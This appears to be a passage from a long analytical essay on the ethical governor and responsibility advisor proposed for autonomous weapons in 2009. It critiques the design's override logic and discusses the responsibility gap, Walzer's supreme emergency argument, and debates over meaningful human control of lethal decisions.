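| 1.2 seconds | The operator's command reaches the robot | False | True | True |

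The operator and the governor each acted to stop the attack, but their combined decisions have enabled the weapon. If the control software still proposes the attack, the robot can now carry it out. This coincidence may be more likely than it looks, because both are responding to the same event. When children run into view, for example, both have a reason to change their decisions at almost the same moment.

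The formula creates a longer-lasting problem if the override stays on. Suppose an operator stops one attack and then turns to another screen, leaving O true. The override then reverses every later decision the governor makes about whether the weapon can fire, so the robot could attack protected targets but not lawful ones.

The same reversal can disable a weapon that its operators want to use. Two people might authorise fire against an approaching vehicle just as the governor, with a better view, clears the attack itself. Their command would then switch the weapon off. This is a safer error, but it still endangers soldiers in the vehicle's path.

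Other parts of the 2009 report would prevent some of these failures if engineers followed them. An override to fire needs two people, so the advisor could reject a stop command from one person that arrives after the governor has refused. The advisor would have to compare the command with the governor's value when the command arrives, not the value the operator saw. The report also says that an operator can stop an attack by setting permission to fire to false. That instruction is safe at any moment, but it is a different rule from the exclusive OR. Arkin and colleagues do not discuss the timing, and an engineer who programmed the table literally would build in the hazard.

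### Separate commands for stopping and firing

A safer design would use two commands with fixed meanings. Let K be true when two people have sent a valid override to fire, and let S be true when anyone with authority has sent a stop. Then:

P = (G ∨ K) ∧ ¬S

The weapon can fire if either the governor or the two key-holders allow it, and nobody has commanded a stop. The two rules give different results in several situations.

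| Situation | Exclusive OR | Separate commands |
|---|---|---|
| A stop arrives just after the governor has refused | The weapon can fire | The weapon cannot fire |
| An operator leaves a stop in force, and the governor later refuses another attack | The weapon can fire | The weapon cannot fire |
| An override to fire arrives just after the governor has cleared the attack | The weapon cannot fire | The weapon can fire |
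| Two people command fire and a third commands a stop | One variable cannot record both commands | The weapon cannot fire |

Repeating a stop is also harmless under this rule, because S stays true. This matters when a frightened operator presses the button three times, or when several people see the same danger. In 2007, the Department of Defense advised designers to consider giving several operators the power to cease fire during tests and training. If each press reversed the last, two operators pressing at once could cancel each other out.

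The 2007 guide already contained most of what a designer would need to avoid the problem. The Department of Defense wanted the final firing switch to have "one and only one function". It also told designers of abort controls to consider commands that arrive late, out of order or in a race with one another. In one of the guide's examples, an operator fires a machine gun while believing that the smoke grenade is selected. An override that reverses the governor's current decision invites a similar mistake, because the operator must know that decision to predict what the command will do.

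If a stop takes priority, one mistaken or disloyal operator could block an attack that two others had approved, and so could an enemy who broke into a console. Someone must also have the power to lift a stop, preferably through a separate command, so that nobody restarts an attack by pressing the stop button again.

Even with separate commands, an override to fire can arrive after the reason for it has gone, or after civilians have walked into the area. The 2021 guide recommends a time limit on safety-significant commands and on permission to attack targets that an operator has confirmed. An override should have a similar limit and apply to a single target.

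It should also lift no more than the two people have agreed to lift. In the cemetery example, they might set aside the prohibition on attacking near a cultural landmark. If an ambulance then drives in, a different prohibition applies that nobody has considered. Under the four-row table, the override reverses the governor's whole answer, so the weapon can still fire. But the check-off procedure lets the operator lift prohibitions one at a time, which suggests a better rule:

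P = G′ ∧ ¬S

Here G′ is the governor's output when it applies every prohibition except those the two people have lifted. The arrival of the ambulance would then block the attack. This version keeps the governor working during an override, when the operators are already taking an unusual risk and may be too absorbed in the target to notice anything new.

### Whether to build an override to fire

Arkin and colleagues doubt that a weapon should have an override to fire, because it could let operators break the laws of war. They "generally" advise against using one, and note that the case in the second row of their table could lead to atrocities. They include the option because, on their reading of Michael Walzer, people may have to break the rules when catastrophe is imminent.

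Leaving out the override has practical advantages. An override meant for rare emergencies would also be available in every ordinary firefight, when soldiers are angry or a commander wants a result. An enemy or a rogue insider could also attack it. And in an emergency, an army would probably have other weapons that soldiers control directly, so it would not need to use a robot to break the rules.

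Even without an official override, an army that wanted to use the robot for a prohibited attack could remove the governor or rewrite its prohibitions. Arkin and colleagues allow for the governor's removal, and say that the system should still show the operator which rules an attack would break. An official override would at least leave a record of the two people who authorised it. Omitting the override makes unlawful attacks harder only if the army also protects the governor and its rules against tampering.

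### Accepting responsibility before a mission

The responsibility advisor also has work to do before the robot leaves base. The designers wanted to make clear who answers for an unlawful attack that follows from an override, and also for one that follows from a badly written rule. The prototype, which they had only partly built by 2009, takes a user through five steps:

1. The user enters a name, a military identity number and the date of the latest training. The system checks them against a server that stands in for the military network.
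2. The user chooses from a list of missions that a commander has already approved. The screen shows each mission's summary and history.
3. The advisor presents the mission's obligations to attack, one at a time and in plain language. The user must accept each one, and then sees related news cases with the laws that applied.
4. The advisor presents any prohibitions that have changed since the user's training, and the user must accept those too.
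5. The user types his or her name to accept final responsibility. The advisor then passes the obligations and prohibitions to the governor.

Operators must review every obligation because only obligations can justify an attack in this design. The explanation of each obligation should show why the attack is militarily necessary, how the robot identifies a lawful target and how it will keep its response proportionate. Training covers the standing prohibitions, so before a mission the advisor shows only the changes to them. This saves time, but an operator who trained two years ago may have forgotten a rule that has not changed.

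The designers tested the prototype in what they called a feasibility experiment. One experimenter acted as a naive user and tried to set up two missions. The first involved the gathering of Taliban fighters in the cemetery. The advisor showed the user an obligation to fire on the fighters but also a prohibition on firing at targets near cultural property.

The second mission came from the Apache video, in which the pilot is told to kill a wounded insurgent. The designers identified several possible violations, including the killing of a prisoner. The advisor told the user about the duties that would apply to prisoners if a drone flew a similar mission.

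The software displayed the right rules for two missions its builders had chosen. The experimenter was not a real newcomer, and the experiment did not measure whether users understood the rules or merely clicked through them. It involved no override, no second person and no time pressure. The important question is whether users with the advisor obey the laws of war better than users without it. The designers said further experiments would examine this, but the 2009 report contains no results from them.

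The Apache case also raises a problem that reminders cannot solve. Someone else instructed the pilot to kill the wounded man. If those two people had held the authority to override a governor, they could have supplied both messages.

### Whether acceptance settles who is to blame

If a pilot bombed soldiers who had clearly surrendered, a court could try the pilot. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, asks whom the court should try if an autonomous weapon did the same. Sparrow writes that greater autonomy makes it harder to hold the designers or commanders properly responsible, in a passage that Danaher (2017), in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap*, calls the classic statement of the argument. The machine cannot be responsible either, because nobody can punish it. An army could still insist on blaming the officer who sent the weapon, but that officer might then answer for actions "over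 which they had no control". Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias had made a related argument about all machines that learn. Manufacturers and operators normally answer for what their machines do, but he argues that nobody can fully predict the behaviour of a learning machine, even in principle, so its makers and users cannot fairly be blamed for it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap in responsibility.

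Arkin and colleagues reply to Sparrow that people can close the gap by openly accepting responsibility at every stage. The commander accepts it for the mission, and the operators accept it for any override. The people who write the rules of engagement, and those who translate them into code, accept it for the rules. Arkin and colleagues also point out that few people consider cruise missiles or the Phalanx, an automatic gun that defends ships, unethical, though both already use force with some autonomy. This comparison is weaker, because a gun that shoots at incoming missiles has a narrower and more predictable task than a robot choosing among people.

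They reply to Matthias that the ethical parts of the design do not use the kind of machine learning he has in mind. The ethical adaptor can change the constraints, but people can read each change, and the advisor must explain it before the next mission. This answers Matthias about the rules, but not about the software that recognises targets, which today usually does depend on machine learning. An operator may know every rule in the governor and still be unable to predict when the robot will mistake a tractor for a tank. The Department of Defense recommends validating learned behaviour before a weapon uses it, but acknowledges that no finite amount of testing is sure to reveal every outcome.

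An override to fire is the strongest case for Arkin's side. Two known people have seen a warning about a particular attack and chosen to go ahead. If they understood the warning and the attack went as they intended, there is no gap in responsibility. Sparrow's argument is much stronger when nobody overrides the governor and it clears an unlawful attack because a programmer forgot a rule or the sensors missed a mosque. The operator typed a name before the mission, but did not choose that attack or know it was unlawful.

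Some philosophers think that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a robot does, much like signing a blank cheque. A court or a victim's family would then know whom to hold to account, but the signatory would have no more control than before, and Sparrow says fair blame requires control. A signature also proves little about what the signatory understood. Roff and Moyes (2016) argue in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons* that a person who presses a button because a computer indicates it, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise human control in any substantial sense. The same applies to someone who checks off a list of violations too quickly to read it.

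The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish worries instead that blame will fall on the wrong person. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame when a complex automated system they had little control over fails. In her comparison, the operator protects the technology and the organisation behind it by absorbing the blame, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where operators received much of the blame even though a light on the control panel had suggested that a valve was closed when it was stuck open.

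A survey from Arkin's own project fits this worry. Respondents held the soldier most responsible for the lethal errors of a robot acting as an extension of that soldier. They blamed the robot's designer 31% less for those errors than for the errors of an autonomous robot. An override turns an autonomous robot into an extension of the soldier, so by these respondents' judgment it would shift blame from the designer towards the operators. The operators, however, might still depend on the robot to identify their targets.

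Suppose a robot reports a missile launcher beside a hospital, and two people lift the prohibition because they believe the launcher is about to fire on a city. The launcher turns out to be a water tanker. The log would contain the violation the operators checked off and their two valid messages, which would look like informed consent to an unlawful attack. To tell whether the operators had been reckless or misled by the robot's report, investigators would also need the sensor images, the robot's stated confidence and the time the operators had to decide. The 2009 report requires a log of the override but does not list these details, and without them the two people who sent the messages would be the easiest to blame.

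## Whether an ethical limit may be broken to prevent catastrophe

Arkin and colleagues justify the override to fire with an argument from moral philosophy. In *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer (1977) asks what soldiers with a just cause should do if obeying the rules might make them lose the war. He describes four answers.

| Answer | What it means in practice | Walzer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore the rules | An army may do whatever helps it to win | He rejects this because civilians have real rights, even against soldiers with a just cause |
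| Use a sliding scale | The more just the cause, the more rules its soldiers may break | He rejects this because it wears the rules away bit by bit |
| Never break the rules | The rules hold whatever the consequences | He finds this too hard a line if an entire people might perish |
| Override the rules in extremity | The rules hold until catastrophe is imminent | He defends this |

Mao Tse-tung bluntly put victory first, mocking the "asinine ethics" of the Duke of Sung, a feudal ruler who lost a battle after refusing to attack an enemy that had not yet formed its lines. Conscientious people find the sliding scale more tempting, since it lets an army break more rules the more just its cause is. But most armies believe their cause is just, so each would keep using the scale to excuse its own violations. Walzer's maxim is to "do justice unless the heavens are (really) about to fall".

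Arkin and colleagues would hold their robot to the absolute rule and allow the exception for extremity only to people.

### The tests of imminence and gravity

Walzer calls the exceptional case a supreme emergency, a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. The danger must be imminent and far worse than the ordinary dangers of war.

The closeness of defeat does not by itself justify breaking an ethical limit. The British politician Stanley Baldwin argued in 1932 that a man with his back to the wall will use any weapon he has, whatever he has promised. Walzer replies that people can accept death rather than kill the innocent, and that we sometimes expect them to. Some defeats also mean only giving up a strip of territory or paying an indemnity, and neither could justify killing civilians.

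Walzer measures the gravity of a threat against Nazism, which he regards as a threat to everything decent in human life. He extends the exception to a single nation facing enslavement or extermination, but hesitates because ordinary morality does not let a person kill a bystander to save his or her own life. He admits that he cannot fully explain why a nation may do more. His best answer is that a world in which whole peoples are massacred is unbearable in a way that a world with some murders is not. In a later essay, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, he limits the exception to "communal death".

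### The bombing of German cities

Walzer's main example is the British bombing of Germany. In June 1940, British orders still required bomber crews to identify and aim at particular targets. In November, after the German raid on Coventry, Bomber Command received instructions to aim at the centre of a city. By early 1942 the orders made built-up areas the aiming points and expressly excluded dockyards and aircraft factories.

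The bombers could hardly have hit a smaller target. A 1941 study found that about two-thirds of the planes sent out attacked their target, and only a third of those, or about 22% of the whole force, dropped their bombs within five miles of it.

Walzer believes that Britain faced a supreme emergency from the summer of 1940 to the summer of 1942. Hitler's armies were winning everywhere, and Bomber Command was the only force in the west that could attack Germany itself. Nobody knew whether the bombing would work. Walzer calls the decision a wager of a definite crime against an immeasurable evil, and thinks leaders had to make it if they had honestly looked for alternatives. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on terrorism sets out the objection that he gives too little weight to the enormity of the crime. On that view, leaders would need very strong reasons to believe that the killing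 would succeed and that nothing else would.

The excuse no longer held by July 1942, when Churchill acknowledged that Russian resistance and American entry into the war had opened other ways to win. Walzer thinks Britain should have stopped bombing cities then, but the raids continued until the spring of 1945, and most of the civilians they killed died after the emergency had passed. Arthur Harris, who led Bomber Command, argued that the raids would end the war sooner and save lives overall. Walzer answers that winning sooner or with fewer deaths is not the same as preventing a catastrophe.

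Walzer rejects the main defence of the atomic bombing of Hiroshima. American leaders weighed the bomb against the deaths they expected in an invasion of Japan. But they needed an invasion only because they insisted on unconditional surrender, and Walzer says they owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation first. In his view, a government cannot use an emergency as an excuse if its own war aims created it.

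The end of an emergency is hard to date, even with hindsight. The Stanford entry, summarising Walzer's argument, puts it in early 1943, about six months later than Walzer himself does. An officer during the war would have found it even harder to tell when the emergency no longer excused breaking the limit.

### Why the decision-maker is still guilty

Walzer argues that the emergency did not make Britain's bombing of German civilians innocent. He holds that their rights did not weaken as the danger to Britain grew, so the bombing overrode those rights and wronged the people it killed. A German child had the same claim not to be killed as a French one. In his view, leaders who give such an order do wrong even if every alternative is worse, and they must bear the guilt.

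Primoratz (2011), in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, argues that a person who breaks the lesser of two moral duties acts rightly on balance but still has a reason for regret. He finds this less paradoxical than it sounds, because one duty can outweigh another without cancelling it.

Walzer is uneasy about how a society should express this guilt. The British government did not give Harris the peerage that other well-known commanders received. Westminster Abbey had a plaque naming the dead of Fighter Command, but Walzer found none for the bomber crews, who had suffered far heavier losses. He thinks the snub did a little to reaffirm the rules of war but also seems cruel, because Harris and his crews had done what their leaders thought necessary, and Churchill deserved a full share of any blame. An override log could lead to a similar injustice if it listed two operators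 but not the leaders whose policy they followed.

### Absolutists and the question of whose catastrophe counts

Absolutists hold that no danger can justify deliberately killing innocent people. In *Mr Truman's Degree*, Anscombe says that choosing to kill them as a means to an end is always murder. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Per Bauhn argues that people are responsible for what they do themselves, so if a leader refuses to bomb civilians and an enemy then commits a massacre, only the enemy is responsible for it.

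Walzer replies that leaders may sacrifice themselves to uphold the moral law, but not their countrymen. An absolutist can answer that the duty to protect one's people, like any other, has limits. Neither side can refute the other here. The absolutist must accept that a people might perish when a crime could have saved it, and Walzer must accept that a government may sometimes choose to kill children.

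The philosopher C.A.J. Coady asks why states should have this exception when other groups do not. Rebels may also speak for a threatened community, and a large company or a desperate individual could make a similar plea. Extending the exception to all of them would make it common, but its appeal depends on its being rare. Coady concludes that nobody should have it. Primoratz, who reports this argument, agrees that the exception is biased towards states but proposes a narrower one. It would apply only when a people faces extermination or expulsion from its land, whether or not that people has a state. A state's loss of independence would not qualify, and Primoratz does not think the bombing of Germany did either.

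*Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption* (Benbaji, 2010) sets out Daniel Statman's objection to the exemption. Statman argues that choosing the lesser evil cannot justify it, because most people who accept the exemption would let a small nation kill more innocent people than it saves. Self-defence might seem to justify this, since a victim may kill ten attackers to save one life. But self-defence justifies killing only people who are responsible for the threat, and a street cleaner or a small child in the enemy's country is not responsible. Statman concludes that the exemption has no moral basis.

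Benbaji answers that the number of deaths is the wrong measure, because killers who deny that their victims have any human worth commit a graver evil than ordinary murder. Leaders may therefore be justified in preventing that evil even if more people die as a result. The argument explains why genocide seems worse than its death toll alone would suggest. It is less convincing as a justification to the street cleaner's family, since the bomber's respect for him does not make his death a smaller loss.

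### Whether the exception would stay rare

Other critics worry mainly about abuse. Stephen Nathanson, another philosopher whom Primoratz discusses, points out that people tend to see any urgent threat as a supreme emergency. Many Americans would have called the aftermath of the September 11 attacks one, and the attackers' supporters probably saw American power as one too. Nathanson argues that an absolute ban on attacking civilians would have better results than one with an exception. *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* raises the related question of whether our enemies could use the idea too.

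The phrase "supreme emergency" has been misused before. Churchill used it to describe Britain's position in 1939, when he wanted to mine the coastal waters of neutral Norway. Walzer judges that there was no such emergency at the time, and that Churchill was using strong language to overcome resistance to breaking the rules.

Statman raises a further difficulty in *Supreme Emergencies and the Continuum Problem* (2012). If a nation may kill thousands of civilians to escape a wholesale massacre, it seems that it may also kill several hundred to escape a smaller one, and so on down to ordinary fighting. He considers treating the rules of war as a kind of contract that excludes such reasoning, but is not sure this works.

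Lund's *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (2011) defends Walzer's exception as tightly limited. Primoratz adds that people can misapply any moral rule, which is not usually a reason to abandon it. Both replies partly answer a philosophical objection to the exception, but they are weaker as a defence of building an override into a weapon, because anyone with the right codes could use it without satisfying Walzer's tests.

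### Military necessity and the 1996 opinion

Walzer's argument is moral and is not a legal defence. In August 1914 the German chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, told parliament that "necessity knows no law" while admitting that the invasion of Belgium broke international law. Walzer notes that the invasion was not necessary, since it only improved Germany's chance of a quick victory.

The modern laws of war reject the chancellor's principle. The states that wrote them already allowed for military necessity, which is why soldiers may kill enemy soldiers, destroy bridges and cause some civilian deaths that they foresee but do not intend. An army therefore cannot appeal to necessity again to escape a rule. When states wanted an exception, they wrote it in, as they did for cultural property in the 1954 Hague Convention, but they wrote none for deliberate attacks on civilians. In 1948,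 American judges at Nuremberg held in the Hostages case, a trial of German generals, that military necessity does not justify breaking a positive rule of law.

In 1996 the International Court of Justice, the highest court of the United Nations, advised the General Assembly that the threat or use of nuclear weapons would generally break the laws of war. But the Court could not decide whether it would be unlawful in an extreme case of self-defence, with the survival of a state at stake.

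Benbaji cites this passage as support for treating supreme emergency as a kind of self-defence. The passage offers little help to someone who wants to override an ethical governor. The Court was advising on nuclear weapons and did not say that their use would be lawful, even in the extreme case. It said in the same opinion that states must never make civilians the object of attack. Its test also differs from Primoratz's, because a state can disappear while its people live on.

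### Correcting the governor and breaking the law

Some overrides to fire are lawful because they correct the governor's mistake in blocking a lawful attack. Two invented cases show how these differ from overrides that break the law.

In the first case, a drone finds a rocket launcher shelling a town from a field with no civilians in it, 200 feet from a cemetery wall. The drone has an instruction to attack launchers, but the governor blocks the attack because its rule on cultural property also covers anything close to a landmark. By the prototype's made-up figures, a Hellfire missile's blast would not reach the cemetery. The attack would be lawful, so Walzer's argument is not needed to justify it.

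In the other case, an army is massacring the people of every town it captures and will reach the last one in two days. A commander on the other side wants a drone to bomb the district where the attackers' families live, hoping that their government will halt the advance. The governor rightly blocks the strike because the people there are civilians.

The danger in this case is as close and as grave as Walzer requires. But the drone could attack the advancing army, whose tanks and supply trucks are lawful targets. Walzer's argument could excuse bombing the families only if lawful attacks had failed or clearly could not work. The bombers of 1941 could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city, but a weapon accurate enough to apply an ethical governor's rules can probably hit military targets, which removes much of the reason for attacking civilians.

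| | Launcher near the cemetery | Families of enemy soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| The governor's refusal | Mistaken | Correct |
| The attack under the laws of war | Lawful | A war crime |
| What people have to judge | The blast radius and who is nearby | Whether a people faces extermination and whether any lawful action could prevent it |
| Effect of the 2009 override | The weapon can fire | The weapon can fire |

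In Arkin and colleagues' design, the procedure that delays an attack on the launcher also lets an operator and an immediate superior authorise a war crime.

Updating the robot's map would not be enough to separate the cases, because the launcher really is close to a cemetery and the operator has no false fact to correct. The rule is at fault, and someone with legal authority would have to narrow it, for example by replacing "close to a landmark" with "within the weapon's damage radius of a landmark". The governor could then check the attack again under the narrower rule, with all its other prohibitions still in force.

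Disputes about proportionality are harder to classify. Suppose the governor calculates that an attack would harm too many civilians for a target of grade 3, and the commander says the target deserves grade 5. The commander may be making an honest correction, since the law leaves the judgement to a reasonable commander, but could also be raising the grade to get an unlawful attack past the software. A second person should therefore review the reasons for a change of grade before the attack, and the person who wants to fire should not choose the reviewer.

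### Who could recognise a supreme emergency

Arkin and colleagues write that a decision to override the laws of war belongs to "a human commander or statesman" and should require several confirmations in the chain of command. But the operator and superior who would hold the two keys are unlikely to know whether the war is about to be lost, whether an ally is coming or whether diplomats are close to a ceasefire.

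The philosopher Brian Orend compares a nation in supreme emergency to a terrified person who grabs a bystander as a shield. He argues that the act is wrong, but that extreme fear may excuse it. Primoratz replies that this could describe a soldier on the battlefield, but not a government. He argues that leaders decide in committees with time to compare alternatives, and that their colleagues would remove anyone too frightened to think. If Primoratz is right, operators are the wrong people to decide whether to break an ethical limit, whether they are under fire or watching a single target from a distant base.

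Leaders have a wider view, but they could rarely consider one robot's refusal before the target moved, and they would not usually need to. The emergency in Walzer's example lasted two years, and the British government responded with a policy. A government in a similar position could debate the matter, change its orders and answer for the decision, so it would not need a control that lets two people at a console decide in seconds that catastrophe is imminent.

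### Leaving out the override to fire

The rival view is that no weapon should have an override that allows it to fire. Arkin and colleagues lean towards this view. Coady's and Nathanson's arguments support it, since both think an exception for emergencies would lead people to kill civilians when no true emergency exists. Leaving the override out of the design is also more secure than a written ban, because even people willing to break the ban would have no override to use.

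Without an override, a mistaken governor can leave people unprotected. The launcher beside the cemetery keeps firing until another weapon reaches it or somebody rewrites the rule. If the drone is the only weapon in range, people in the town may die because a programmer defined "close" too broadly. Members of a patrol may also die if the governor wrongly classes their attackers as civilians. Nobody knows whether these deaths would outnumber the victims of a misused override.

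A designer could avoid much of the downside by giving operators a way to correct the governor but no way to break the law on purpose. Operators could supply evidence that a fact was wrong, or ask a legal adviser to narrow a rule, and the governor would then make a new decision. Dishonest operators could still abuse this, for instance by reporting that an occupied school was empty. But they would have to lie about something investigators could check, and a lie about the school would not lift the prohibition protecting the hospital next door.

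### What a written override rule would have to specify

An army that still wanted an override to fire would need to settle at least these points in advance:

1. **The type of refusal.** The rule must separate false facts, badly written prohibitions and deliberate violations, and give each its own procedure. It must also cover refusals that arise because the governor cannot identify the target.
2. **Limits that nobody may lift.** Killing prisoners is an obvious candidate, since it is hard to imagine a catastrophe that a robot could prevent by doing so.
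3. **The catastrophe.** Walzer's wording and Primoratz's would admit different cases. The rule must say whether a state's loss of independence counts, and whether the threatened people may be someone else's.
4. **Imminence.** It must say what evidence shows that the danger is close.
5. **Alternatives.** Decision-makers must show that lawful attacks, other weapons and negotiation have failed or could not work in time.
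6. **The chance of success.** The rule must say whether a wager is enough, as Walzer thinks, or whether there must be strong evidence that the attack will prevent the catastrophe.
7. **The judges.** It must name the offices that can declare a supreme emergency, and keep that decision separate from the operators' messages.
8. **Expiry.** Besides the limits on each override, any declared emergency should end unless leaders renew it. The British raids continued for almost three years after Walzer's excuse had lapsed.
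9. **Responsibility.** The record must include the leaders who declared the emergency as well as the operators, and an independent body must investigate.

A state could lawfully adopt the parts of such a rule that deal with corrections, but not the parts on supreme emergency if they allowed deliberate attacks on civilians. Those parts would set out in advance when its forces may commit a war crime.

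## The view that a person must approve every lethal action

Many opponents of autonomous weapons want a weapon to stay disabled until someone has considered a particular attack and approved it, whereas an override to fire involves people only after the machine has blocked an attack. Some of these opponents would require this approval even for a machine that never broke the laws of war.

### Judging a particular attack

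Proportionality depends on judgement more than any other part of the law. Devitt explains in *Meaningful Human Command* (2023) that each commander must assess it personally, and that courts then ask what a "reasonable military commander" would have decided. Supporters of human approval argue that nobody can make this judgement in advance, because it depends on the circumstances of each strike, such as who is inside a particular house on a particular morning.

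Conditions can also change after launch. In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, Amoroso and Tamburrini doubt that an army can take every feasible precaution without human judgement, because unexpected events disturb the normal behaviour of robots. They add that software built with machine learning sometimes makes bizarre mistakes that a human operator would easily notice.

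The philosopher Peter Asaro writes that "Justice itself cannot be delegated to automated processes" (quoted in Shany and Shereshevsky, *Programmed to Obey*, 2025). In his view, human judgement is part of what makes a system of justice, so even a program that always reached the right answer would not meet his objection, because it would not have judged anybody. The argument fits judgements of proportionality better than it fits an attack on a lone tank in an empty desert, where there is little to weigh.

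### Killing without a human decision

According to the dignity argument, a machine cannot understand what a life is worth, so it treats the person it kills as an object that matched a description. The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller takes the argument's core claim to be that only a moral agent may decide to kill.

An autonomous weapon does not understand the worth of a life, and neither does a bullet. A person fires the bullet, but defenders of autonomous weapons can say that people also programmed and launched the robot. The legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky concede that if the attack is lawful, it is unclear what morally separates a soldier's decision from the decisions of those people. The soldier may know very little, for instance when firing at coordinates from a distant command centre whose software proposed the target.

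One possible answer is that the soldier decides about a particular person, while the programmer and the commander decided about a category, such as armed men inside a kill zone, before anyone knew who would be there. But an operator who approves a symbol on a screen knows little more about the victim than the programmer and commander did, so the dignity argument supports requiring approval only if the approver can see whom the weapon will kill.

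Other writers emphasise compassion. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee warned that autonomous weapons "lacking in human compassion and judgment" raise difficult questions about the right to life. Heller objects that anyone who cites soldiers who show compassion must also consider those who deliberately kill civilians.

### The freedom not to shoot

While fighting in the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw an enemy soldier jump out of a trench and run along the top of it, half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell admitted he was a poor shot, but said he held his fire partly because of the trousers. He had come to shoot at "Fascists", he wrote, but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature". Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with stories of other soldiers who spared enemies they could lawfully have killed.

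Shany and Shereshevsky base their case against autonomous weapons on such stories. They accept, for the sake of argument, that these weapons may be more precise than people and better at following the law. But the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy combatants without obliging them to. A soldier can decline out of compassion, for moral reasons, or on an unpredictable impulse. An autonomous weapon without human control would always use force to the full extent the law allows.

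Arkin's ethical governor would probably have allowed the shot that Orwell declined to take. The running man was an enemy soldier who had not surrendered and was not wounded, so no prohibition would have protected him, and an instruction to attack enemy soldiers, which the design calls an obligation, would have applied. A programmer could add a rule to spare men who are holding up their trousers, but could not list every reason a soldier might have for deciding not to kill.

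Soldiers who are free to spare an enemy are also free to be cruel, and Arkin argues for robots largely because soldiers misuse this freedom. Shany and Shereshevsky reply that they are defending soldiers' ability to choose, not claiming that soldiers are kind. In their view, people keep their humanity in war partly because they can always step outside the role of soldier.

Preserving this choice is harder to justify if more civilians die as a result. Mercy like Orwell's mostly benefits enemy combatants, since the law already forbids soldiers to aim at civilians. If autonomous weapons did kill fewer civilians, keeping people in charge would spare some soldiers but lead to more civilian deaths. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that the laws of war are pragmatic and exist largely to reduce suffering. Some scholars conclude that the law could permit, or even require, autonomous weapons that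 do less harm. Shany and Shereshevsky say their argument "raises the normative bar" for this reasoning, a modest and plausible claim. It would be hard to refuse a large reduction in deaths, though a small one might not justify giving up the choice.

Their argument also does not require approval for every attack. They define meaningful human control as an operator's ability to intervene in the targeting decision during the engagement, which a supervisor with a veto would have. Yet Orwell's story is a reason to require approval. He spared the man by doing nothing, but with a veto over an autonomous weapon he would have had to notice the trousers, decide and press a button before the weapon fired.

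### What makes an approval meaningful

Meaningful human control requires that people have enough information, time and power over an attack for the decision to be theirs. Article 36, a British campaign group, made the phrase central to the debate from 2013. Amoroso and Tamburrini think its vagueness helped it spread, because governments could support it without first agreeing on what makes a weapon autonomous.

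Roff and Moyes's objection to pressing a button without understanding applies here too. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the UN talks that made a similar point, but did so to argue that control is the wrong thing to require. Supporters of human approval conclude instead that the approver needs proper conditions for deciding. Asaro's list of these conditions, which Devitt quotes, includes training, good information and enough time to deliberate.

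An operator needs information about the surroundings as well as the target. Before approving an attack on a truck, an operator should be able to see the truck and the queue outside the bakery next to it. A label reading "hostile vehicle, 94%" gives the operator no basis for judging the attack. Amoroso and Tamburrini would require weapon software to give operators information they can understand and reasons for what it proposes. They would also require states to train operators in the limits of autonomous targeting.

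The time an approver needs varies with the attack, since checking a lone tank is quicker than checking a block of flats. Devitt notes that training can speed up intuitive reactions but not reflective reasoning. An approver should at least have time to ask a question and hear the answer.

An operator does not have real power to refuse if the system fires when a countdown ends. The operator then has only a veto, even if the button is marked "approve". A refusal must also last, because it does not protect anyone if the software proposes the same truck every ten seconds or passes the request around until somebody agrees. Operators are also not free to refuse if they will be punished for it.

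Amoroso and Tamburrini want human control to prevent unlawful attacks, make someone accountable and ensure that a moral agent takes the decision. A rushed approval may provide only accountability, since it lets investigators identify who approved the attack but doesn't make a mistake any less likely. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, can have the same result even when the operator has time.

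### Levels of human supervision

Noel Sharkey divided human supervision of weapons into five levels, which Amoroso and Tamburrini adopt with slight changes. They would let the required level depend on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it behaves, rather than apply a single rule to all weapons.

| Level | Who does what | When Amoroso and Tamburrini would allow it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person selects the target and starts the attack | By default |
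| 2 | A program suggests several targets, and a person chooses which to attack | By default |
| 3 | A program selects a target, and a person must approve before the attack | By exception, for targets that people identified and mapped beforehand, or where a person confirms that there are no civilians |
| 4 | A program selects and attacks targets, and a person supervises and can abort | By exception, for defending sites or vehicles with people in them |
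| 5 | A program selects and attacks targets, following goals that people set at the start | Never |

The simplest rule requiring a person to approve each attack corresponds to level 3, so Amoroso and Tamburrini's default is stricter than that rule. An operator at level 2 has to compare several possible targets, while an operator at level 3 can simply approve the one shown on the screen.

They would write the exceptions as "if-then" rules and have states agree on them internationally. One rule might be that if a gun defends a crewed ship against missiles, then a supervisor with a veto is enough. Features that make a weapon less predictable, such as learned decision-making, waiting over an area for targets to appear, and operating in a swarm, would count towards requiring a higher level of human control.

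This proposal deals with the most awkward objection to universal approval, that a crew under missile attack may die while waiting for it. Amoroso and Tamburrini name the Phalanx gun, Israel's Iron Dome and Germany's MANTIS as systems that could stay at level 4. All three exist mainly to shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or shells, but the exception as worded would also cover a sentry gun that protects a staffed border post by shooting at people who approach. A safer exception would specify what the weapon may attack as well as what it defends.

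The level 3 exceptions depend on facts that can go out of date. People may choose a building from a map on Monday, and refugees may move in by Thursday. An approver can catch this only with a current view of the building, so an exception that allows a lower level of control should still require the same standard of information.

### Why some want prohibition

On Sharkey's scale, a robot with an ethical governor is at level 4 while an operator watches it and at level 5 when nobody does. Improving the governor cannot satisfy someone who thinks that only people may decide to kill. The governor may stop the robot from killing unlawfully, but software still chooses which lawful targets to kill. Those who doubt that programmers can encode the law have a further reason to reject the governor.

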